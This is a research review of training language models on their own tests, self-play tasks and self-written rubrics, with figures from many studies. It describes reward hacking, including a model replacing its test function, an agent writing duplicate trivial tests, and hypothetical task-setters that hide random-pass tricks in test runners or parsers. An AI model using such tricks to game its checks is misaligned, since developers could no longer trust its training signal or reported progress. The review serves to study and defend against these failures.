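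Another trial did use generated tests as a reward. A 4-billion-parameter model that CURE had already trained wrote the tests, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained against them for 150 steps. Its gains in writing both code and tests were comparable to those from training on trusted tests. *Code-A1* reports a similar result for a small coding model. Training on fixed tests from its specialised test writer led to about the same accuracy as training on human-written tests (56.75% versus 56.23%).

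These trials show that a model's tests can be good enough to train on. But the test writer in the CURE trial had learned its skill from trusted tests, and it got no reward when the other model passed. The trial was also short, so the model being trained had little time to find and exploit weaknesses in the tests. A later section discusses whether a separate test writer is a sufficient safeguard.

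### From choosing an answer to training on the result

When a developer uses tests only to choose among finished programs, the model that wrote them isn't rewarded when programs pass. It still makes mistakes, but nothing pushes it toward tests that are easy to pass. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests that a large model wrote for this kind of use. Only 166 of them (0.06%) contained a check that is true by definition, and the programs failed the average test 37% of the time. A few useless tests among thousands hardly affect a ranking, but they could matter a great deal in training, where rewards can make a rare behavior common. The model that learned to replace its test function at first did so in only 0.09% of its answers.

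Under simple assumptions, the same quantity, μ, determines both whether selection works and whether training works. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses training with a reward that makes mistakes. It defines J as the share of correct programs that earn the reward minus the share of wrong programs that do. If the reward comes from one randomly drawn test, correct programs earn it with probability pᵤ and wrong ones with probability pᵤp₀₁ + (1 − pᵤ)p₀₀, so J equals μ.

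With the group method described in the first section, the average score of correct programs exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, gives the same rule of thumb, that errors multiply the training signal by J. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, training eventually eliminates wrong programs if J is at all positive, though more slowly with noise, and makes them dominate if J is negative. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors in the reward, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

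The passing runs in the previous section have a J of about 0.07. For the test suites that Cuadron and Gupta collected, J is about 0.26 for GLM-5.2 and −0.31 for Claude Fable 5, though both figures come from only a few projects.

The reassuring part of this theory assumes that every wrong program is equally likely to earn the reward. In practice, tests catch some mistakes every time and others never. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct, 54% have a mistake that the tests always catch, and 6% have one that they always miss. J starts at 0.9, because all the correct programs pass and only a tenth of the wrong ones do. Training removes the programs that fail, and then every remaining wrong program passes, so J drops to 0. If the correct programs and the undetected wrong ones grow in proportion, the model ends up with 87% correct programs and 13% wrong ones that training cannot remove.

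This is no worse than selection, which would also pick a wrong program from those that pass 13% of the time. Zhang found roughly this pattern when training models from three families on weak but fixed tests. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong shrank slightly in one family and stayed flat in the other two. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs came from 18 of the 250 problems, so fixing a few test suites would have removed much of the error.

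A policy that also writes the tests can change J. In the MONA experiment, the ordinary agent wrote ten copies of one test, which a correct program would also have passed, so J was 0 and the tests did not favor correct code over the hack. Selection cannot cause this decline in J, because the outcome does not affect how the model writes its next test.

### Training without any trusted tests

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on self-written tests without the trusted tests that CURE relies on. Its baseline rewarded a model's programs for passing all the tests the model had written, and gave no reward for the tests themselves. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding benchmarks fell from 34.7% to 31.1% when the tests were fixed in advance, and to 32.9% when the model wrote new ones during training. Two other models also got worse, one of them only slightly.

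The baseline's tests were too poor to learn from, even though nothing rewarded making them easy. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tests were too weak to challenge an improving coder. Requiring programs to pass every test may also have hurt. With the useful tests in the earlier table, a correct program would pass all of eight tests only 17% of the time, because a single invalid test is enough to fail it. Counting the number of tests passed instead would average out such errors.

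ZeroCoder's own method bases rewards on agreement. The model writes eight programs and eight tests, and a rule such as CodeT's picks a group of programs that are probably correct. Those programs earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. A test earns a point for accepting a program from the chosen group, and more for rejecting mutants of that program. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored between 35.1% and 39.8%, depending on the selection rule.

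This is the best evidence that a model can improve at coding by training on its own tests alone. The size of the gain is uncertain, because changing one setting of the selection rule lowered the result from 39.8% to 36.3%. The design also avoids the problem in the MONA experiment, because a test's reward depends on agreement and mutants and does not increase when the model's code later passes the test.

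The selection rules still became less reliable during training. Fan and colleagues checked the chosen programs against official tests at intervals and found that the share of wrong ones fluctuated and sometimes rose, which they call "selector drift". A rule tuned to the model's early mistakes can fit its later ones badly. They raised the coding score to 42.2% by retuning the rule before every training step, using ten problems with trusted answers that also supplied some trusted rewards. When they kept those ten problems but stopped rewarding tests for rejecting mutants, the score was 35.3%, barely above the untrained model's 34.7%.

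## How do self-play systems keep their own tasks and tests from becoming trivial?

ZeroCoder's model wrote its own tests, but people supplied the programming problems. In other systems, one model sets the tasks, solves them and supplies the checks. This is a form of *self-play*, training in which one model fills several roles. A model that sets its own tasks could earn easy rewards from trivial ones. To guard against this, designers reward the task-setting role for tasks that the solving role often fails, and they check every task against something the model cannot rewrite, such as an existing program or the Python interpreter. So far, the outside check seems to matter more than the reward for setting hard tasks.

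### Five files that define a bug

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from real software projects. Its system, which researchers at Meta and two universities released in December 2025, gives a 32-billion-parameter model a project's code and everything needed to run it, but no instructions for running the project's tests. Training updates the same model in two roles, one that breaks the code and one that repairs it.

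To set a task, the model explores the project and submits five files:

- a script that runs a chosen set of tests
- a list of the test files involved
- a parser, which turns the script's output into a record of passes and failures
- a patch that puts a bug into the code
- a patch that deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug

The test-weakening patch imitates real bugs, which usually survive because a project's tests miss them. Suppose the project contains the sorting function from the first section and its edge-case suite. The model could make the function drop repeated numbers, then delete the test that checks that [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3, 3], so the remaining tests would pass. The solver would later get the deleted test as its task description.

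### Checks against the original project

A program then checks the five files by running them. Every listed test file must exist in the original project, and the script must report a minimum number of passing tests on the original code. The bug must make a minimum number of those tests fail, and the weakening patch must then make some of the failing tests pass.

The bug must also change a minimum number of files, and each changed file must contribute to the test failures. To check this, the program restores one changed file at a time and requires at least one failing test to pass again. Wei and colleagues call this inverse mutation testing, because it uses the tests to judge the bug.

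The original code therefore serves as a reference solution and the bug as a mutant. The checks reject a test suite that accepts everything, because none of its tests fail after the bug is added. They also reject a suite with impossible demands, because the original code can't pass it. But they do little to guarantee that a suite will catch other wrong programs. The solver can read the deleted test, so a repair that treats [3, 1, 3] as a special case could still pass.

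The solver starts with the broken code, the weakened tests and the reverse of the patch that weakened them. It gets no plain-language description of the bug. The system deletes the project's version history, so the solver can't look up the original code there. The solver may edit any file, but the system restores the listed test files from the original project before grading, so tampering with them gains nothing. The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

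When a repair fails, the system can turn the resulting code into a new task, so the tasks also include mistakes the model made while trying to fix code. It stops after one such round, because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

### A reward for bugs that are hard but fixable

The reward for setting a task depends on the solve rate, s, which is the share of repair attempts that succeed.

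| Result | Reward for the task-setter |
|---|---|
| The files fail a check | −1 |
| No attempt succeeds (s = 0) | −a |
| Some attempts succeed (0 < s < 1) | 1 − (1 + a)s |
| Every attempt succeeds (s = 1) | −a |

Wei and colleagues set a to 0.8. If two of eight attempts succeed, s is 0.25 and the reward is 1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55. If all eight succeed, the reward is −0.8. The reward for a trivial bug is therefore 1.35 lower than for one the solver fixes a quarter of the time. In the MONA experiment, by contrast, an easier standard produced a higher reward.

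Eight attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The last term accounts for the chance that all eight attempts fail, which lowers the reward from nearly 1 to −0.8. The average reward peaks at 0.37 when p is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best solve rate at around 0.2, where the average is only slightly lower, at 0.34. A bug that the solver fixes only one time in twenty earns an average reward of −0.28, because all eight attempts fail about two-thirds of the time.

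### How much the reward contributed

Self-play raised the share of problems solved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems. The self-play model did better throughout training than a copy trained on the same projects with human-written or human-checked bug descriptions and tests. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, which self-play never did, so practice with the format cannot explain the gains. Still, the comparison used only one model and one collection of human data.

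The solve-rate reward seems to have contributed little to the solver's performance. When the researchers replaced it with a reward of 1 for passing the checks and −1 for failing them, the solver did almost as well. They suggest that the model can learn little from a single noisy number about what makes a bug hard.

The instructions mattered more. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the model made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least. Telling the model to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing in bugs made by undoing past changes to the project worked best. People therefore helped keep the tasks from becoming trivial by writing the prompts and setting the minimum numbers of files and tests.

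Generating new bugs during training also helped. A solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play improved less, possibly because those bugs did not change as it learned.

The model cannot rewrite the original code, the original test files or the checks. No experiment removed these, so there is no direct measure of how much the result depends on them. But the system worked nearly as well when the task-setter was rewarded only for passing the checks, which suggests that it depends on them heavily.

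Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) later had less success in *SWE-growth* with their own version of the method, which started from 101 real bug reports and a different model with 30 billion parameters. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose only from 27.7% to 29.1%, about as much as scores varied between evaluation runs. In a separate check of 63 generated tasks, the solver failed all four attempts on 47 and passed all four on only 3. Under the group method, the solver could learn nothing from those 50 tasks, nearly all of which were too hard.

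### How a cleverer task-setter could win

An appendix to the Self-play SWE-RL paper describes how a task-setter could earn the highest possible reward while the solver learns nothing useful. The task-setter would have to control the solve rate regardless of what the solver does, most simply by writing a test that passes at random a fifth of the time.

Requiring tests to give the same result every time would not prevent this. A test could compute a number from the text of the submitted code and pass the code if the number falls in a certain range. Each submission would always get the same result, but the result would have nothing to do with the code's quality. The test could include a special case for the original code to get past the checks.

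Restoring the original test files keeps this trick out of the tests. However, the model also writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads the results, and in principle it could hide the trick in either. Even if both were locked, the model could put the random failure in the project's code and scramble that code until the solver could not find the failure.

In another strategy, which Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision, the task-setter keeps setting harder versions of one kind of task. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, for example, the task-setter can keep adding digits as the solver improves. This keeps the solve rate at the ideal level without any trick, but the solver practises only multiplication.

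These strategies are theoretical, and a model would need some understanding of its own training to plan the more elaborate ones. The advice in the appendix is to base tasks on varied real code and to keep the task-setter close to its original instructions. This implies that the method is safest when training does not push the task-setter too hard towards its own reward.

### When Python supplies the answer

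*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses no real projects. A model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits a set of examples. In the program-writing task, half the examples stay hidden, so memorising the visible ones is not enough. Programs must run without errors, avoid certain risky packages and give the same output when run twice.

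The model can choose the question, but it cannot change what Python does with the program. It also cannot supply a wrong reference answer to an output question, because the correct answer is whatever the program outputs, regardless of what its author meant. A sorting function that drops repeated numbers therefore makes as good a question as a correct one. This avoids invalid tests, but only by not checking whether a program does what somebody wanted, which is what matters in most software work.

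The task-setter earns 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on the task, but earns nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. It therefore stops earning anything for a function that returns its input unchanged once the solver always predicts the output. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected.

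Here too, the reward for difficulty contributed only modestly. Another 7-billion-parameter model, which started at 39.8, reached 46.8 with the full method and 45.4 when the researchers trained only the solving role, so about four-fifths of the gain came without training the model to set tasks. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found that the tasks got harder during training, but that changing the reward to favour tasks the solver gets right half the time lowered final accuracy by 2%.

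### What happens without the outside check

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of self-play depends on Python's check. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and predict their outputs, with and without requiring each program to run and give the same output twice. They also varied the solver's reward. In some runs, an answer earned 1 if it matched Python's output. In others, its reward was the share of the model's sixteen answers to the same question that agreed with it, whether or not they were right. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 14%.

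| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the check | Accuracy without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Python's output | 71% | 0.2% and 0.6% |
| Agreeing with its other answers | 67% in both runs | 0.2% and 0.7% |

Without the check, a model rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 steps, it was earning nearly the full reward with almost no correct answers. Models rewarded for correct answers also failed, because their tasks filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on details such as how Python displays decimals, so there was no longer a predictable answer to learn.

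With the check, even the models that received no feedback on whether an answer was right improved greatly. When a program has a definite output, the model's most common answer is presumably right often enough to make agreement a useful guide to correctness.

The researchers also tried letting through a fraction of the rejected programs while using the agreement reward. Accuracy was still 65% when they let through 20% of these programs, but only 0.4% when they let through 40%. A filter that admits every sound task and 40% of the unsound ones has a J (the measure from the previous section) of 0.6. Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts slower learning at that level, not collapse. The comparison is loose because their J describes reward errors on a fixed set of tasks. In self-play, a bad task can also affect which tasks the model writes next, so errors can build up.

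Even with only 5% of rejected programs admitted, the gap in the training figures between the agreement reward and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test questions hardly changed, so a developer watching only those questions would have missed the wider gap.

The filter is not always necessary. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language where every program that runs outputs exactly one whole number. There, models rewarded for correct answers did not collapse without the filter, though they did not clearly improve either. Avoiding collapse required a definite answer to every task, which the language's rules guaranteed.

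### A task with its own checking function

Most agent tasks have no answer that Python can compute. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) had an 8-billion-parameter model write tasks for tool-using agents, such as handling a shop's returns or booking flights. The model tries out the tools, then writes an instruction, a checking function, an example solution and three failure cases. The system keeps the task only if the function accepts the solution and rejects all three failures.

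This tests for validity and discrimination, but the model wrote both the right answer and the wrong ones. The model cannot change the tools or how they update the shop's records, so an example solution has to work when the system runs it. But nothing outside the model checks whether the result matches the instruction, so a shared misreading, such as confusing a return with an exchange, can go undetected.

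One of the researchers read 50 attempts at tasks from each version of the filter. Requiring a working example solution removed many impossible tasks but made false passes more common. Some checking functions were so lenient that they passed an agent that had done nothing. These functions would accept any example solution, so the filter kept them while discarding most of the strict ones. In one version, 47.7% of tasks had a checking function that ran, but only 9.5% of tasks, about a fifth as many, also had a solution that passed. If one in twenty of the functions that ran had accepted everything, the tasks using them would have made up a quarter of those that remained.

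Adding the failure cases removed every false pass from a sample of 50, although the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Only 5.2% of tasks passed this filter, and many of those were still impossible, such as a request to return "one of my latest orders" that did not specify which one.

Training on the surviving tasks raised the model's average success rate on four sets of real test tasks from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the same model judged success by reading the record of each attempt, reached only 12.9%. In that method the model also wrote tasks without trying the tools first, so the checking functions may not explain the whole difference.

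The task-setter in this experiment was a fixed model that earned no reward, so it had no incentive to write lenient checks. If it had one, it could get a lenient check past the filter by writing three absurd failure cases. Rewarding low solve rates would discourage lenient checks but encourage faulty ones that reject most good work, because a low solve rate can result from either a hard task or a broken check.

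### Valid tasks that teach nothing

An outside check can guarantee that a task has a right answer, but not that the task is worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. They trained one copy of a model to invent theorems and another to prove them, aiming to solve as many of 3,323 target problems as possible.

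In a long run with only a solve-rate reward, the invented theorems became convoluted. More than 80% had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The prover had more solvable theorems to practise on but solved fewer of the target problems. This resembles the tunnel-vision strategy, in which the task-setter finds one way to adjust difficulty and keeps using it.

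Having a frozen copy of the model score each theorem for relevance and clarity kept the theorems normal. It raised the projected final share of targets solved from 65.5% to 67.1%, a small gain given that the projections can be off by about a point. Giving the theorem writer the targets seems to have mattered more. When it had neither the targets nor the scores, self-play did no better than ordinary training on the targets alone.

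Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, found a similar drift with bugs in short Python programs. The model made and fixed the bugs, while the tests came with the tasks and did not change. Its ability to fix realistic bugs improved at first, then declined as its own bugs became stranger. Ordinary self-play raised the average share of bugs fixed from 25.8% to 29.1%. The researchers then drew on 900 reference bugs, giving some to the solver for practice and rewarding the bug writer for producing similar ones. Using both methods raised the share to 36.1%, while either alone reached at most 30.9%. As few as 50 reference bugs helped, but they came from the same kinds of source as the bugs in the final evaluation, so a developer would need examples of the bugs the model will meet in use.

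## What changes when the agent writes the checklist for open-ended work?

Developers can automatically reject a coding task if its Python program crashes, but no program can check whether a research summary is right. They instead have a judge, usually a language model, score such work against a rubric. An agent that writes its own rubric can earn more reward by writing easy criteria, as it can by writing easy tests, or by writing criteria so vague that the judge wrongly marks them as met. In the most direct experiment so far, rewarding a model for meeting its own rubrics improved its answers but made its rubrics worse at identifying good answers.

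### How a rubric becomes a reward

The usual reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight on offer:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / W

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, sₖ is 1 if the judge decides the criterion holds and 0 if not, and W is the sum of the positive weights. Mistakes to avoid have negative weights, and a negative total counts as 0. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall. Under that scheme, a rubric for summarising a trial of a blood-pressure drug might look like this.

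| Criterion | Category | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the size of the fall in blood pressure | Essential | 4 | yes | no |
| Names the comparison treatment | Important | 2 | yes | yes |
| Mentions a limitation of the trial | Important | 2 | no | yes |
| Explains technical terms | Optional | 1 | no | yes |
| Uses headings | Optional | 1 | no | yes |
| Claims that the drug prevents strokes, which the trial did not measure | Pitfall | −3 | no | no |
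| **Reward** | | | **0.6** | **0.6** |

Summary B leaves out the main result but still gets the same reward as summary A. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, when the reward is a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. One remedy is to group criteria so that they earn credit only if all of them are met. If the first two criteria were grouped this way, summary B's reward would drop to 0.4.

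An agent that writes its own rubric could replace all six criteria with ones like "discusses the trial" and "uses clear language", and both summaries would score 1.

### From judging answers to writing the criteria

Training on open-ended work involves producing answers, writing the criteria and judging the answers. In early systems, the model in training produced and judged the answers, while people controlled the criteria.

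In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model write four answers to each request and score them against a fixed five-point list that gave points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. They then trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. Two rounds of this raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%. The model also became a better judge, but that improvement may not last. When *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran a version of the method for four rounds, the judge agreed with people 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and then 61.5% of the time.

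Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, learned partly by judging itself on tasks with no automatic check, such as research reports. According to *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the model compared pairs of answers using a limited set of rubrics. Ye and colleagues wanted criteria harder to exploit, so they scored each answer separately against a rubric specific to the question. They took the rubrics from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria.

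A 32-billion-parameter model judged its own answers throughout training, so the judge changed as the model did. On 1,000 hard conversations, its score from an outside judge, GPT-4.1, rose from 0.147 to 0.500, compared with 0.446 when a frozen copy of the model was the judge during training. Self-judging did no visible harm to this score, even though the untrained model rated its own answers at 0.288 and GPT-4.1 rated them at 0.147. However, the trained model's answers became less concise and readable. GPT-4.1 used the same physicians' criteria, so its scores could reveal lenient judging but not gaps in the criteria.

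### What the rubric writer earns its reward for

Systems from 2026 also train a model to write the criteria, usually while keeping the judge fixed. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* uses problems with known answers and rewards criteria if meeting them correlates with reaching the right answer. *EvoLM* (2026) rewards criteria that rank pairs of the policy's answers correctly. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a different system from *EvoRubric*, rewards criteria for distinguishing between answers and for resembling rubrics prepared in advance. These rewards all discourage criteria that every answer meets, much as rewarding tests for rejecting broken programs discourages trivial tests.

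An agent's criteria can still stop distinguishing between its answers. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed *EvoLM* and trained one 8-billion-parameter model to answer and to write rubrics in alternating phases of fixed length. On 100 test prompts, the share whose answers all earned exactly the same reward stayed around 30% for 800 steps, then rose to 44% by step 1,000, leaving the model nothing to learn from those prompts.

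Answers can get equal scores because they are alike or because the rubric doesn't capture their differences. In response, Chen and colleagues built RACE, which retrains the rubric writer only on prompts where the answers differ but get nearly the same score. RACE beat the fixed schedule on all eight benchmark tasks.

However, RACE's reward for the rubric writer relies on the rubric that failed. The system takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers under the old rubric and rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between them. Suppose the old scores were 0.82 and 0.80. A new rubric that gives 0.90 and 0.70 earns the full reward of 1, and one that gives 0.70 and 0.90 earns −1. If the second answer was actually better, training penalises the rubric that ranked the two correctly. When the old scores tie, an arbitrary rule decides which answer counts as better. The benchmark results suggest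 that the old order is right often enough to be useful, but on some prompts this reward will reinforce a mistake.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) does not train the model that writes the rubric. One model sets a task based on a Wikipedia article, and another has to answer it by searching for the facts, without ever seeing the article. A frozen copy of the starting model writes a rubric from the article and uses it to judge the answers. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on eight open-ended benchmarks had risen from 37.7 to 43.1.

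The quality of the criteria mattered more than the quality of the judging. When Kwan and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter rubric writer with a model half that size, the average score fell by 2.8 points, whereas varying the judge from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed it by at most 0.7 points. The smaller writer often left out the article's specific facts, so any answer on the topic would meet its criteria. The judge also tended to give longer answers higher scores. Without a length penalty, the trained model's average fell to 32.8, below its score before training.

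### Better answers and worse rubrics

In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu and colleagues had the policy write a rubric before answering. They compared a reward for meeting that rubric with a reward for meeting a reference rubric supplied with the task.

| Main reward in training | Score of the answers | Accuracy of a judge using the model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 53.2 | 71.7% |
| Meeting the reference rubric | 56.8 | 74.6% |
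| Meeting its own rubric | 57.2 | 68.1% |
| Both | 57.9 | 73.6% |

The answer scores are averages over three instruction-following tests. The last column shows how accurately another model picked out good answers when it used rubrics written by the model in training.

Yu and colleagues found that rewarding the model for meeting its own rubrics improved its answers slightly more than rewarding it for meeting the reference rubrics. But the rubrics it wrote got worse under its own reward, ending below the base model's 71.3%, while they improved under the reference reward. This is good evidence that the source of the reward caused the decline, because the model and the tasks were the same.

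Yu and colleagues think the rubrics became cues that guided the model's own writing. The decline could also be explained by easier criteria, or by criteria that became reminders specific to this model, which are demanding for it but don't help in judging other models. Either way, a developer could not safely use these rubrics to measure whether the model is improving.

To discourage short, trivial rubrics, the system gives a bonus that is highest for ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. The model can still write ten trivial criteria. Training also lasted only about 90 steps, while the ordinary agents in the MONA experiment took about 500 to start writing ten copies of one test.

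The combined reward gives the external reference rubric a weight of 0.3 and the model's own rubric 0.5. The reference rubric's smaller weight was still enough for the model's rubrics to improve.

### Three ways for criteria to become easy

An agent that sees the answers while writing the checklist can add criteria those answers already meet. If a model already ends every summary with a list of limitations, the criterion "ends with a list of limitations" gives it a point without any improvement. *MetaRubric*, which uses the policy's answers to revise a rubric, acknowledges that the standard can drift toward what the policy already does.

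Criteria can also become so vague that a judge accepts almost anything. In an example from *MetaRubric*, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires asking where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. A looser criterion, such as "considers the patient's location", would make this mistake more likely.

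Finally, a criterion may require only that the answer mention something. In the drug-trial rubric above, an invented limitation would earn the same two points as a real one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content carried 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a writer can list what an answer should include but not every way it could mislead.

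The policies in that study did not write these criteria, so the imbalance was there without any incentive to make the rubric easy.

### Is the rubric at fault, or the judge?

A model can earn an undeserved reward because the judge misapplies a good rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. To separate the two causes, Mahmoud and colleagues first gave stronger judges the same rubric and attributed any disagreement with the training judge to that judge. They then asked strong judges to compare answers with and without the rubric, and attributed any disagreement between the two results to the rubric.

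The first comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger judges checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, never stated the required point, or mentioned only something related.

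*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence with an 8-billion-parameter model. On HealthBench's hard questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. Late in training, the two judges disagreed on about 40% of all criteria in the same direction, with the training judge marking them as met and the stronger judge rejecting them. A fixed difference in strictness could explain a constant gap, but not one score rising while the other falls.

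*MetaRubric* tested more directly whether a judge's credit depends on an answer's content. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and removed the content the criterion required, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the researchers removed the generic statements instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore raised the chance of credit by only 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. These differences correspond to about 0.11 and 0.25 on the earlier measure J, though J would probably be higher on a sample that included answers the judge had refused credit.

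A better judge does not fix a bad rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the better training judge, strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The judges without the rubric are also models, so people might rank the answers differently. Still, the result fits the imbalance in the criteria, many of which rewarded adding material and few of which rewarded checking it or leaving it out.

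Criteria that reward a response for including something carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench, even though physicians wrote them. The same imbalance may explain why Ye and colleagues' model became wordier.

All three studies used rubrics that the policy did not write. A policy that writes its own rubric could exploit both faults together by learning to choose the kinds of criteria its judge tends to get wrong.

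### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. For example, a policy can satisfy "well organised" on every prompt by opening with a bulleted summary. To make such shortcuts less reliable, Yang, Guo and colleagues ignore a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, but always keep at least three. They score all sixteen answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the comparison stays fair.

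Near-duplicate criteria weaken this protection. If three criteria all reward neat formatting and the system drops each independently with probability 0.5, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria as a group, which raises that chance to 50%.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on the medical questions, and from 50.4 to 57.4 on research questions. On the research questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

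Stopping training early might have worked as well as dropout. Without dropout, the medical score peaked at 31.2, above the dropout run's later average. To find that peak, a developer needs either a stronger judge, which here cost about twenty times as much, or some other signal. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and they compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the gap between the two was narrowest within 100 steps of the stronger judges' highest score.

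Dropout cannot add a missing criterion. It also doesn't protect against an agent writing ten trivial criteria, because an answer that meets all ten also meets any five of them.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in a rubric before the policy can find them. Its system, RubricArmor, has a model write a bad answer meant to get full marks under the rubric. If other models confirm that the answer gets full marks and has a serious defect, a repair model revises the rubric so that the answer fails at least one criterion. A reviewer then checks that the other valid criteria are still there. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one case, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia, and the original rubric checked only the name.

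A judge using the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. Attacking the rubric accounts for much of the gain, since a version that wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric reached only 72.8%. In reinforcement learning, the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

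A repaired rubric may still penalize a defective answer only slightly. An answer that fails one of ten equally weighted criteria earns 0.9, more than a sound answer that misses two. The policy also has thousands of attempts to find a weakness that seven rounds of attack missed. For self-written rubrics, the method would at least expose trivial criteria, provided that the attacker gains nothing when the policy scores well.

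### Revising the wording but keeping the requirements

A rubric fixed before training cannot be updated to counter tricks that the policy learns later. *MetaRubric* revises the rubric between stages of training, but a revision may only clarify a requirement, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with reference judgments on separate cases and passes a check that the meaning has not changed. It also gives more weight to criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that keep minor criteria from outweighing essential ones. As a related safeguard, *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a permanent set of criteria alongside an adjustable one.

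*MetaRubric* also changes how the judge gives credit. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of these three scores counts. A vague answer that gets 1 for satisfaction but 0.1 for content therefore gets 0.1.

The full system raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points compared with training against a standard judge and an unrevised rubric. On HealthBench's hard questions, the gain was 2.5 to 3.2 points. Part of the gain may come from another component, which rewards answers that let a small model answer factual questions correctly, so these figures are only weak evidence that revising the rubric helps.

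Tying every revision to the first rubric also preserves that rubric's omissions. If the policy had written the first rubric, this safeguard would keep any easy requirements in it.

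## Can an agent's report on its own work be part of its reward?

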